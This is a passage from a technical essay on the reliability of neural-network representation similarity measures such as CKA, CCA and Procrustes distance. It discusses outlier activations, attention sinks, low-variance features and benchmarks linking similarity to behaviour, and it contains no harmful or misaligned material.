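Davari and colleagues also tested how much CKA scores can change while a network keeps working. They started with a trained CIFAR-10 network and its CKA map, the grid of scores between all pairs of its layers. They then trained the network further to keep its original outputs while matching a different map that they had chosen.

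The original network's accuracy was 85.9%. Training that made the first and last layers highly similar changed it to 85.4%, training that made all the layers similar to 85.5%, and training that made them all dissimilar to 85.4%. With RBF CKA, the corresponding accuracies were 85.5%, 85.4% and 84.3%. Davari and colleagues also drew a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot in the CKA map while keeping accuracy above 85%. They gave wide ResNet-34s nearly the same map as a narrow one. The wide networks' accuracies were 93.7% to 93.9% before the change and 93.2% to 94.1% after it.

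The training goal did not specify how to change the map. When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, they found that a subset of images from one class had moved away from everything else, which is the kind of change the theorem describes.

The experiment shows that networks with very different maps can have nearly the same accuracy, but it does not show that ordinary training moves between such maps. Davari and colleagues write that many applications may never encounter some of these changes, and that they do not mean to cast doubt on earlier work with linear CKA. They advise most caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled. Checkpoints of a single run are safer in that respect, since nobody trains them to produce a particular score. For these checkpoints, evidence about outliers that ordinary training produces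 is more useful.

### Dominant datapoints in image networks

Very deep or wide image networks often have a long run of consecutive layers with CKA close to 1 between every pair. In a heatmap these layers form a bright square, known as block structure. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that the block appears when the first principal component explains a large share of a layer's variance, and that removing this component nearly eliminates the block. As that share nears 1, linear CKA approaches the squared cosine similarity between the two layers' first components, and the other components barely affect the score. Each layer in the block still applied a nonlinear transformation to its input, so the layers were not copies of one another despite their high CKA.

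Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small number of images. Most test images had small projections onto it, but some had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant datapoints looked alike. They all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. A solid image in the right shade of blue activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did.

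When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three ResNet-164s they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. Blocks were strongest with the linear kernel, but the dominant images also affected the results with cosine and RBF kernels. The cosine kernel discards the length of each activation vector, but the dominant images' vectors still point in similar directions and form a separate group.

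The paper also tracked block structure through training. In a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, the first principal component explained most of the variance in the layers after about 30 training steps. The heatmap comparing layers within each checkpoint had some structure after one epoch and changed little after epoch 20. But the checkpoints' similarity to the finished network stayed low for much of the first half of training, and the dominant images kept changing long after the block had formed. A second run with another seed showed the same pattern.

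A heatmap comparing layers within one checkpoint shows only that the layers share some dominant images. Its pattern can stay the same from one checkpoint to the next while the dominant images change from ones with blue backgrounds to ones with white backgrounds. A researcher who looked only at these heatmaps would conclude that the network's organisation was complete by epoch 20.

The similarity-to-final curve has the opposite problem. It can fall sharply when the dominant images change. In a ResNet-164, Nguyen and colleagues tracked one image that was dominant at the end of training. Its projection onto the first component fell sharply at epochs 120 and 240, when the network's representations were also highly dissimilar from the final ones. Someone reading the curve would therefore conclude that the network twice lost its final representation and then recovered it. The timing suggests that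 the dominant images caused the drops, but only recomputing the curve without them would show whether the rest of the representation had changed too.

The next table shows how large both effects can be for a hypothetical set of 10,000 images whose ordinary activations have a participation ratio of 25. At each checkpoint, 100 of the images have an extra component that is 30 times as long as a typical activation vector and points in the same direction for all 100.

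| What changes between the two checkpoints | Linear CKA, all images | Linear CKA, dominant images left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different 100 images become dominant, and everything else stays the same | 0.0006 | 1 |
| The same 100 images stay dominant, and all the ordinary activations change completely | 0.9995 | 0.003 |

In the first row, 9,800 images have exactly the same activations at both checkpoints, but the score makes the layer look as if it has been replaced. The score in the second row makes the layer look settled when almost all of it is still changing.

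Dominant datapoints could also make layers appear to settle from the bottom up when they don't. Blocks often begin in the second of a ResNet's three stages, so the layers near the input may lie outside them. If the dominant images keep changing until late in training, CKA will show the upper layers settling late, even if the ordinary images' representations settled at the same time throughout the network. The original SVCCA evidence for bottom-up convergence could be affected too, because the 99% rule may keep very few directions when one component accounts for most of the variance.

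Networks do not need block structure to work well. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20% of its variance. This removed the block, and accuracy rose from 94.3% to 94.4% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 75.1% for a ResNet-218 on CIFAR-100. Randomly changing the colours of training images, or using much smaller batches, also weakened the blocks. Two studies of the same architecture could therefore report that its representations develop differently because their training settings differed. Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied large networks trained on small datasets, where blocks are most common, and they leave language models to later work.

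### Very large activations in Transformers

The outliers in Transformers are mostly tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found very large individual activations in many families of language models, including LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon. The paper's rule of thumb is that an activation is massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. Massive activations occur in a few fixed neurons, usually at the first token or at a delimiter such as a full stop, and barely depend on the rest of the text. They occur alongside attention sinks, which are tokens with little content that receive much of the model's attention. Each attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the available tokens, and when none of them is useful, most of the weight goes to a sink.

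These activations persist across layers because the residual stream carries them. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they typically emerge in early layers and that their spread largely disappears in networks without residual connections. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as occurring only in intermediate layers. Sharing these activations can therefore make intermediate layers look alike.

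In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations across the checkpoints of nine Pythia models. There were none at initialization. By the end of training, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model and 3,200 times the median in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, this ratio generally rose until training ended. In the first few and last few layers, it peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then fell.

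In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the massive activations and attention sinks emerged together early in training, around step 1,000, in Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. At the same time, the representation became compressed, with most of its squared size in one direction. They proved that a large enough activation on the first token forces this compression. If x₀ is the first token's activation vector, the largest singular value σ₁ of the matrix of a text's token activations satisfies σ₁² ≥ ‖x₀‖². When ‖x₀‖² far exceeds the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, nearly all of the matrix's squared size is therefore in one direction.

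Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not measure CKA, and their proof is about an uncentered matrix. Centering removes whatever all the rows share, so the effect on CKA depends on which tokens the rows represent. If every row is a first token, centering removes most of the spike. If every row is the last token of its text, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, the spike is normally absent. But if the matrix contains every token, the dominant direction separates first tokens from all the others. Averaging each text into one row divides the spike by the number of tokens, so the dominant direction may then mostly reflect text length.

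Suppose a study uses every token of many 2,048-token texts and that, by the end of training, the first token of each text has an activation vector 1,000 times as long as the others. Suppose also that the other tokens have a participation ratio of 25 and that their representations at the earlier checkpoint are unrelated to their final ones. The table shows linear CKA with the final checkpoint as the first tokens' vectors grow longer.

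| Length of first-token vectors at the earlier checkpoint (typical token = 1) | Linear CKA with the final checkpoint |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

The score is almost 1 long before the spike reaches its full size, although no ordinary token resembles its final state. In Pythia, such a curve could jump from near 0 to near 1 around step 1,000, when training is less than 1% complete, and then stay flat. (The public checkpoints leave a gap between steps 512 and 1,000, so nobody can date the jump more precisely from them.)

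The jump would mark a real event, since the attention sinks in LLaMA3 8B disappeared when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP output that creates the spike. CKA would therefore show correctly when the sink formed, but it would also make the whole layer look settled when it wasn't. Later changes would be hardest to see with CKA in the middle layers, where the spike is largest. Those layers could seem to settle before the layers below them because of the size of the spike, not the order of learning.

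CKA would not show which neurons carry the spike, because it is invariant to rotation. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three Pythia-410M models trained with different random seeds and found no overlap between each model's three largest sink neurons. In the run they followed closely, the three neurons that ranked highest at the end of training already held the top ranks by about step 4,000. Two such models could still have a CKA near 1 if both separate the first token from the others. Within a run, CKA could also fail to show the spike moving from one neuron to another.

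Diehl Martinez and colleagues' evidence for bottom-up convergence in Pythia is less vulnerable to this problem, because they recorded what each sublayer added to the residual stream. The spike can dominate the outputs of only the few sublayers that add or cancel it, whereas in the stream it affects every layer between them.

CKA heatmaps of language models have the same problem as those of image networks. *CAST* (2025) uses RBF CKA to divide Transformer layers into three blocks, which it interprets as phases of feature extraction, compression and specialization. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also divide the layers into three phases, but they place the boundaries where the massive activations appear and fade. A heatmap could therefore have three blocks because the middle layers share massive activations that the outer layers lack. Recomputing the heatmap without the sink tokens would test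 this.

The choice of tokens may determine whether the spike appears in a study's results. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models of this kind one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In the same paper, activations in Llama-3-8B never exceed about 40, and explaining the variance takes hundreds of components at every depth. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large activations in almost all layers of Llama-3-8B, at the special token that begins each text. Both findings could be right if the first analysis excluded that token.

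Some language models have a milder version of the problem, in which a few dimensions dominate across ordinary tokens too. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions drove the variation in similarity between token representations. Removing one of them often completely changed which tokens were most similar, but the models' behaviour depended on these dimensions far less. The paper measured cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, not CKA, but strong variation in these dimensions across tokens should affect linear CKA too.

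### Features that take up little variance

A network can also learn an important feature that hardly changes the CKA score. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks reported both perfectly on new data, and both features had the same role in the output.

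The follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. The network did use the hard feature's direction, since shifting the activations along it flipped the network's answers about that feature and no others.

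Suppose the remaining 45% of the variance is spread evenly over 45 directions that stay the same. Linear CKA between a checkpoint without the hard feature and one with it is then 0.995. The network has gone from chance to perfect accuracy on half of its task, but most plots would not show the difference from 1. The plain CCA mean is only slightly more sensitive. If the new direction previously contained unrelated noise, the mean is 46/47, or about 0.98, because only one of the 47 directions has changed.

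Learning order is one cause of the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank, though the easy feature still dominated. Another cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Common features also took up more variance than equally difficult rare ones. The networks had learned the rare features just as well, so this difference did not show up in their accuracy.

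If features learned early generally end up stronger, a similarity-to-final curve based on CKA will rise early, whatever the pace of learning. The table shows a layer that learns four features one at a time, with variances of 50, 20, 10 and 5. Each feature reaches its full variance as soon as the layer learns it.

| Features learned | CKA with the final state, strongest first | CKA with the final state, weakest first |
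| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.996 | 0.42 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

The layer learns at a steady pace in both columns. Judged by CKA, though, it seems to have settled after a quarter of its learning if it learns the strongest feature first, and to go through a sudden transition at the end if it learns the weakest first. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that learning the strongest feature first is more common, so CKA is most likely to hide late stages of learning.

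Real training is less tidy than this example. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew noticeably while the network was learning the hard feature. A drop in CKA between checkpoints from that period could therefore come mostly from the easy feature. The drop would still coincide with the learning of the hard feature, but the direction that changed most would represent the easy one.

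The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Using the distance tables of representational similarity analysis, Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard features did not look especially similar to each other. With linear CKA, a checkpoint that has learned only the easy half of a task could likewise score nearly the same as one that has learned all of it.

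The bias is common but not universal. ResNets trained to report the colour, shape and texture of single objects represented shape most strongly, although colour was easiest to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training) ended with a slight bias towards hard features. Even in these networks, the easy features were dominant earlier in training, when the hard ones had already been learned well. In Transformers, the favoured feature also differed between parts of the network, so learning the same feature could visibly change one layer's curve but not another's.

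### Checking a curve for dominant examples and directions

The share of variance in the first principal component is a useful warning sign, and a study can plot it next to each similarity curve. When it is high, the next step is to recompute CKA without the examples that have the largest activations. The same examples have to be left out at every checkpoint being compared, including any that dominate at only one of them, because the dominant examples change during training. In language models, choosing tokens by activation size is safer than always dropping the first token, because McClendon and colleagues found that the position of the sink varied between seeds.

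If the CKA curve keeps its shape after the outliers are removed, they are not responsible for that shape. If the shape changes, both curves are informative, because a spike or a group of dominant images is part of what the network has learned, but only the curve without outliers describes how most inputs are represented.

*All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardizing each neuron to the same variance, which stops a single neuron from dominating. But the CKA score would then depend on how features are assigned to neurons. A rotation could spread one strong direction over hundreds of neurons, and standardizing each neuron would do little to weaken that direction.

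Changing the architecture would allow a cleaner test. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) trained models with the Pythia-410M architecture, with and without a learned gate on the output of the attention step. Without the gate, the middle and later layers developed strong attention to the first token during training, and by the end the first token's activations in those layers were unusually large. With the gate, both effects were much weaker. Comparing CKA curves from a gated and an ungated run on the same data would show how much of a supposed stage depends on the spike.

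Leaving out extreme examples does not reveal a low-variance feature, because its directions are weak for ordinary examples too. If the feature is known in advance, researchers can track it directly. Lampinen and colleagues did this by fitting a linear regression from the feature's value to the activations at each checkpoint, then dividing the variance the regression explained by the total variance at the end of training. Because the denominator is fixed, growth in a strong feature cannot make a weak one appear to shrink. This method can only follow features the researcher has labeled, whereas CKA needs no labels.

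## Whether similarity scores track what a network does

Researchers can train a network to produce almost any CKA map without losing accuracy, and a network can learn half of its task while its CKA barely changes. These results are a reason to test how closely similarity scores follow behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) judges measures by their sensitivity and specificity. A good measure responds to changes that affect what the network can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity).

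### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Ding and colleagues compared CKA and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) with an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. This is the difference left between two representations after the best rotation of one onto the other:

d² = min ‖XU − Y‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections U, and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding and colleagues first center both matrices and divide each by its Frobenius norm, so the overall size of the activations drops out. The squared distance is then 2 − 2P, where

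P = ‖XᵀY‖_* / ( ‖X‖_F · ‖Y‖_F )

P runs from 0 to 1 and can be read like a CKA score. When one neuron of the two-neuron layer from the first section grows by a factor of 100, XᵀY has singular values 6 and 200, and P is 0.51. For the same change, CKA is 0.32 and CCA is 1.

The angle whose cosine is P is called the angular shape metric. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a family of such metrics, with a setting α that controls how much each layer is whitened before the rotation. With no whitening (α = 1), the metric is the angle whose cosine is P. With full whitening (α = 0) and layers of equal width, its cosine is the mean CCA correlation.

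These angles are true distances, so the distance between two checkpoints cannot exceed the sum of the steps between them. Suppose a layer moves 5 degrees at each of 18 steps during training. If it ends 90 degrees from where it began, it moved steadily in one direction, but if it ends 10 degrees away, most of the movement was back and forth. CKA scores between neighbouring checkpoints cannot be added up this way.

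### How much must be deleted before a score reacts

Ding and colleagues began with two simple tests on BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The first compared five pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the matching layer 7 from layers 4 and 10, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers four or five apart.

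In the second test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the weakest. To measure the effect, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They counted a deletion as detectable once its dissimilarity score exceeded the usual score between networks trained from two random seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
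| --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

At CKA's threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components remain, and more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing has gone.

The order follows from how each measure weights the components. If λ is a component's variance, then after deletion CKA equals the square root of the remaining fraction of total λ², and P equals the square root of the remaining fraction of total λ. The next table gives the scores for the 100 directions used earlier, whose singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The PWCCA scores are calculated with each direction in its own neuron, weights from the full layer, and deleted directions counted as zero.

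| Weakest directions deleted | Linear CKA | Procrustes (P) | PWCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 of 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.85 |
| 85 of 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 97 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The thresholds for BERT also depend on the seed baseline, which suits comparisons between different networks. Two checkpoints from one run share a seed, so a drop in CKA smaller than these thresholds can reflect a real change, though it would be invisible on most plots.

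### Rank correlations with behaviour

The first test treats any reaction to the random seed as a fault, but seeds can change what a network does. Ding and colleagues therefore built a set of benchmarks that measure behaviour directly. In each benchmark, the reference is the most accurate representation in a collection. For every other representation, they record its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy. The benchmark score is the rank correlation between these distances and accuracy gaps.

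The benchmarks contain 30,480 comparisons. They use ten BERT base models with different pretraining seeds, 100 BERT base models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds, 100 smaller BERT models with every combination of ten pretraining and ten fine-tuning seeds, and 100 ResNet-14 image classifiers. Some benchmarks measure probe accuracy, and others measure the whole model's performance on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. The table gives Spearman correlations.

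| What varies | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, sentiment (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
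| Both seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image network, seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image network, seed and layer | Probe, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Image network, seed | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10C) | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

There are no PWCCA scores for image networks because the layers had more neurons than there were examples, which is the case the width theorem covers.

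Procrustes distance is rarely the best measure, but it is always close to the best when any measure works. CKA does poorly when the change is in weak components, and PWCCA does poorly when different seeds add noise to those components. Ding and colleagues explain this with two representations that have the same directions but different strengths along them. Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between their singular values. CCA distance is zero, and CKA depends on fourth powers of the singular values, so the largest ones dominate. In the two-direction example with variances of 100 and 1, the strong direction gets 100 times the weight of the weak one in Procrustes distance and 10,000 times in CKA.

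That weighting is still steep. In the example based on Lampinen and colleagues' networks, P is 0.975 when the hard feature is missing, so it reflects the difference hardly better than CKA, which is 0.995.

The models differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary data, so the measures detected differences that affect behaviour only on other data. CKA did as well as the other measures in layers 6 and 7, but by the last layer its correlation had fallen to 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for PWCCA.

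No measure worked well on the out-of-distribution data involving antonyms, numbers or corrupted images. For images with altered contrast, the correlation was negative, at −0.23 for Procrustes distance and −0.15 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy varied less among these models than it did on HANS, or because it is hard to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together.

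The correlations near 0.9 also need care. Depth strongly affects probe accuracy in BERT, so any measure that grows with the distance between layers will do well on the first two rows. Training time would have the same effect in a checkpoint study, because accuracy and similarity to the final checkpoint both tend to rise during a run. Their rank correlation could be close to 1 even for a layer that drifts at random. Comparing several runs at the same step would be a better test.

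### No measure wins everywhere

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of testing in *ReSi*, a benchmark with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether a measure can separate groups of networks that learned different things. The groups differ in whether they trained on true or random labels, how far they could rely on a planted shortcut, or how much the researchers altered the training data. The last test checks whether layers become less similar the farther apart they are.

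In each cell of the table, the first number is for BERT on film reviews and the second is for a ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. Jaccard similarity measures how much each example's nearest neighbours overlap between the two representations. The rows for accuracy, predictions and layer order contain rank correlations. In the other three rows, 1 means perfect separation of the groups.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | SVCCA | Jaccard |
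| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.08 / 0.29 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Prediction difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
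| Altered training data | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

Across the whole benchmark, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranks first for images. Procrustes distance stays in the top half throughout, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that it is consistent. SVCCA does not stand out in any domain.

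Preparing the data differently can matter as much as choosing another measure. The benchmark includes a second version of Procrustes distance that keeps the overall size of the activations. On BERT, this version scores 0.86 at separating true from random labels, while the normalized version scores 0.49. Activations often grow or shrink during training, so the two versions could give quite different curves for the same run.

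The benchmark doesn't compare checkpoints, and apart from the layer-order test it uses only the last hidden layer. CKA's first place for language therefore only weakly supports using it to determine when changes occur in the lower layers of a language model. The result does give some support for using CKA as a default, provided it is used with a second measure.

### When function and representation separate

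The benchmarks show how often representation and function vary together in particular collections of networks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly when the two must vary together in linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the hidden representation. The second layer can undo any invertible map applied to the hidden layer. It can also cancel input directions that are irrelevant to the task, so the hidden representation can include those too.

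Perfect solutions to a task can differ so much in their hidden activations that Braun and colleagues could choose one whose activations trace the outline of an elephant. They also moved a network at random among perfect solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the network's output never changed. A hidden layer can also stay the same while the network's function changes, if only the layers above it change. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a study of continual learning, where networks learn several tasks in turn. In that study, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

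For a given task, all perfect solutions that minimize the sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer. They have the same Gram matrix, so linear CKA between any two of them is 1. Perfect solutions that instead minimize the sum of squared weights also share a Gram matrix, but it usually differs from the first. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each minimizing one of these sums, and still have a CKA below 1.

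Braun and colleagues then looked for pressures that would favour the economical solutions. Good performance on new data does not require them, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

( ‖W₁X‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F + constant ) / 2P

where P is now the number of training examples and X has one column per example. Suppose a single hidden neuron has an activation of 2 on a single example and an output weight of 2. The squares add up to 8. If the activation is 8 and the output weight 0.5, the output is still 4, but the squares add up to 64.25, so weight noise does about eight times as much damage.

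Many training recipes penalize large weights, and gradient descent may favour small ones even without an explicit penalty. Similarity scores may therefore be more informative for ordinarily trained networks than the elephant example suggests. But shrinking weights could also make a checkpoint study misleading. A network that already fits its data can keep moving towards a solution with smaller weights, and its similarity to the final checkpoint would keep rising while it learns nothing new about the task.

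Nonlinear networks can also have different representations but make the same predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then changed its activations for 1,024 training images until together they formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In a separate experiment, they made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding neurons whose activations no later layer uses. Most of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise added to its weights. These experiments show which representations are possible, but not how much a network's representations vary among them in ordinary training.

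### Model stitching

Model stitching tests directly whether network B can use network A's representation. It joins A's lower layers to B's upper layers with a small layer, and the researcher trains only that layer. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique for convolutional networks.

Csiszárik and colleagues, whose stitching experiments gave the earlier evidence that accuracy can survive a drop in CKA, compared two ways of fitting the joining layer. Direct matching uses only the activations, fitting a linear map from A's to B's by least squares. Task-loss matching trains the joining layer through B's upper layers so that the combined network gives the right outputs. On ResNet-20, task-loss matching recovered nearly all of the accuracy at most layers, while direct matching did fairly well at some layers and very badly at others.

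They also tracked several similarity scores while the joining layer trained. As the combined network improved, CKA between its stitched activations and B's own fell. The share of variance explained also fell, as expected, because training had started from the least-squares map, which maximizes it. The closest geometric match was therefore not the most useful one for the upper layers.

Csiszárik and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues, who studied stitching independently in 2021, could join even very different architectures for the same task, such as a Transformer and a residual network. Good networks may learn compatible representations, but the joining layer may also be doing some of the classification. An affine map between two layers of 512 neurons has 262,656 adjustable parameters, while a linear classifier from 512 neurons to ten classes needs only 5,130. If A's lower layers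 make the classes linearly separable, a joining layer trained on the task can learn to identify the class itself and send B's upper layers activations that produce the correct output.

The gap between the two ways of matching is a warning sign of this, because direct matching doesn't use the task's outputs. But the gap can also appear when the two representations hold the same useful information, because least squares fits high-variance directions closely whether or not the upper layers depend on them.

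Stitching results are more convincing when the joining layer is more restricted. Csiszárik and colleagues found that in later layers a pure rotation, fitted by the Procrustes method, worked as well as an unrestricted least-squares map. A control with untrained lower layers also helps. Suppose the finished network has 92% accuracy and the stitched one 90%. If stitching in untrained lower layers gives 60%, the trained layers account for 30 of the 32 points between the control and the finished network. If the untrained layers already reach 88%, the trained layers account for only 2 of the 4 points.

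A poor stitching result is not conclusive either, because training the joining layer can stop at a poor solution. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results when they initialized the layer with the least-squares map, and they treat stitched accuracy as a lower bound.

Their experiments joined finished networks, but the method can also be used on two checkpoints from one run. The researcher can place the lower layers of an early checkpoint under the upper layers of the finished network. Because the neurons already correspond, the researcher can first try this without a joining layer, which removes the main objection to stitching.

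### Which parts of a layer are enough

Another functional approach removes most of a layer and checks whether the model still behaves the same. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) did this at eight checkpoints and six depths in seven language models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B. They broke each layer's activations into about half as many components as the layer has neurons. They gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushed the weights towards zero. They put the reduced activations back into the model and measured how much its predictions changed.

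The result depended on the goal used to choose the weights. The table gives typical values across the seven models. Replacing every activation with the layer's average would give an activation error of 1.

| Goal | Share of total weight kept | Activation error | Loss of accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce the activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 |
| Preserve the model's predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 |

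A reduced layer can thus lack nearly all of the original variance and still give almost the same predictions. CKA depends on variance, so much of what it measures in these layers may matter little for the next prediction. The test covers one predicted token per text, and other predictions may need other components.

Bernas and colleagues found that, at later checkpoints, the reduced layers changed predictions more in the Pythia models but less in EuroBERT-210M, a multilingual encoder. Despite its title, the study doesn't identify when a concept becomes sufficient. It sets no threshold for sufficiency and doesn't follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next.

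Bernas and colleagues also tried to rebuild the final checkpoint's activations from an earlier checkpoint's components with a learned linear map. They acknowledge that, as with stitching, success may reflect the flexibility of the map as well as continuity in the model. One result shows this weakness clearly. The rebuilt activations should preserve predictions best when the final checkpoint serves as its own source. This held in all seven models for two of the four ways of finding components, but the earliest checkpoint did better than the final one in five models for one of the other two ways and in six for the other.

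### Checking the claim that layer 3 settled by 20% of training

Suppose a study of an image classifier reports that "layer 3 settled by 20% of training", because linear CKA between the layer's representations at the 20% checkpoint and the final one is 0.95. Five increasingly demanding checks show how much of this claim is justified.

Suppose a researcher claims that layer 3 learned early because its CKA with the final layer 3 is already 0.95 at an early checkpoint. The researcher can check this against the untrained network by computing CKA between layer 3 at step 0 and layer 3 at the end of training. If this baseline is 0.2, the layer has covered about 94% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, and the claim stands for now. If the baseline is 0.9, the layer has covered only half the distance. Most of the similarity was present before training, so the researcher can't conclude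 from the 0.95 that layer 3 learned early. A low rescaled score doesn't refute the claim, though, because rescaling can understate progress when features grow in strength.

The researcher should recalculate both the score and its baseline with the unbiased estimator. If they hardly change, there were enough images. If they fall a lot, the original score was partly an effect of sample size, and the researcher should report the debiased score and add images. With 4,096 equally strong neurons and 500 images, for example, a standard CKA of 0.95 corresponds to a debiased score of about 0.54.

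The researcher can remove the dominant examples, the images with the largest activations at either checkpoint, and compute the score again. If the score stays about the same, the claim that the layer has settled applies to ordinary images. If it drops sharply, only the representations of the dominant images had settled. If it rises, the representations of the other images had settled more than the curve suggested, and those of the dominant images were still changing.

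**A measure with different invariances can check the linear CKA result.** Mean CCA correlation, computed on more than twice as many images as neurons, is a better choice than Procrustes distance, which once normalized has the same invariances as linear CKA and differs only in how it weights directions. If the mean CCA correlation is also high, the weak directions have settled along with the strong ones. If it is low, the results support only the narrower claim that "the strongest directions of layer 3 settled by 20% of training". The last check tests whether the weak directions matter to the task.

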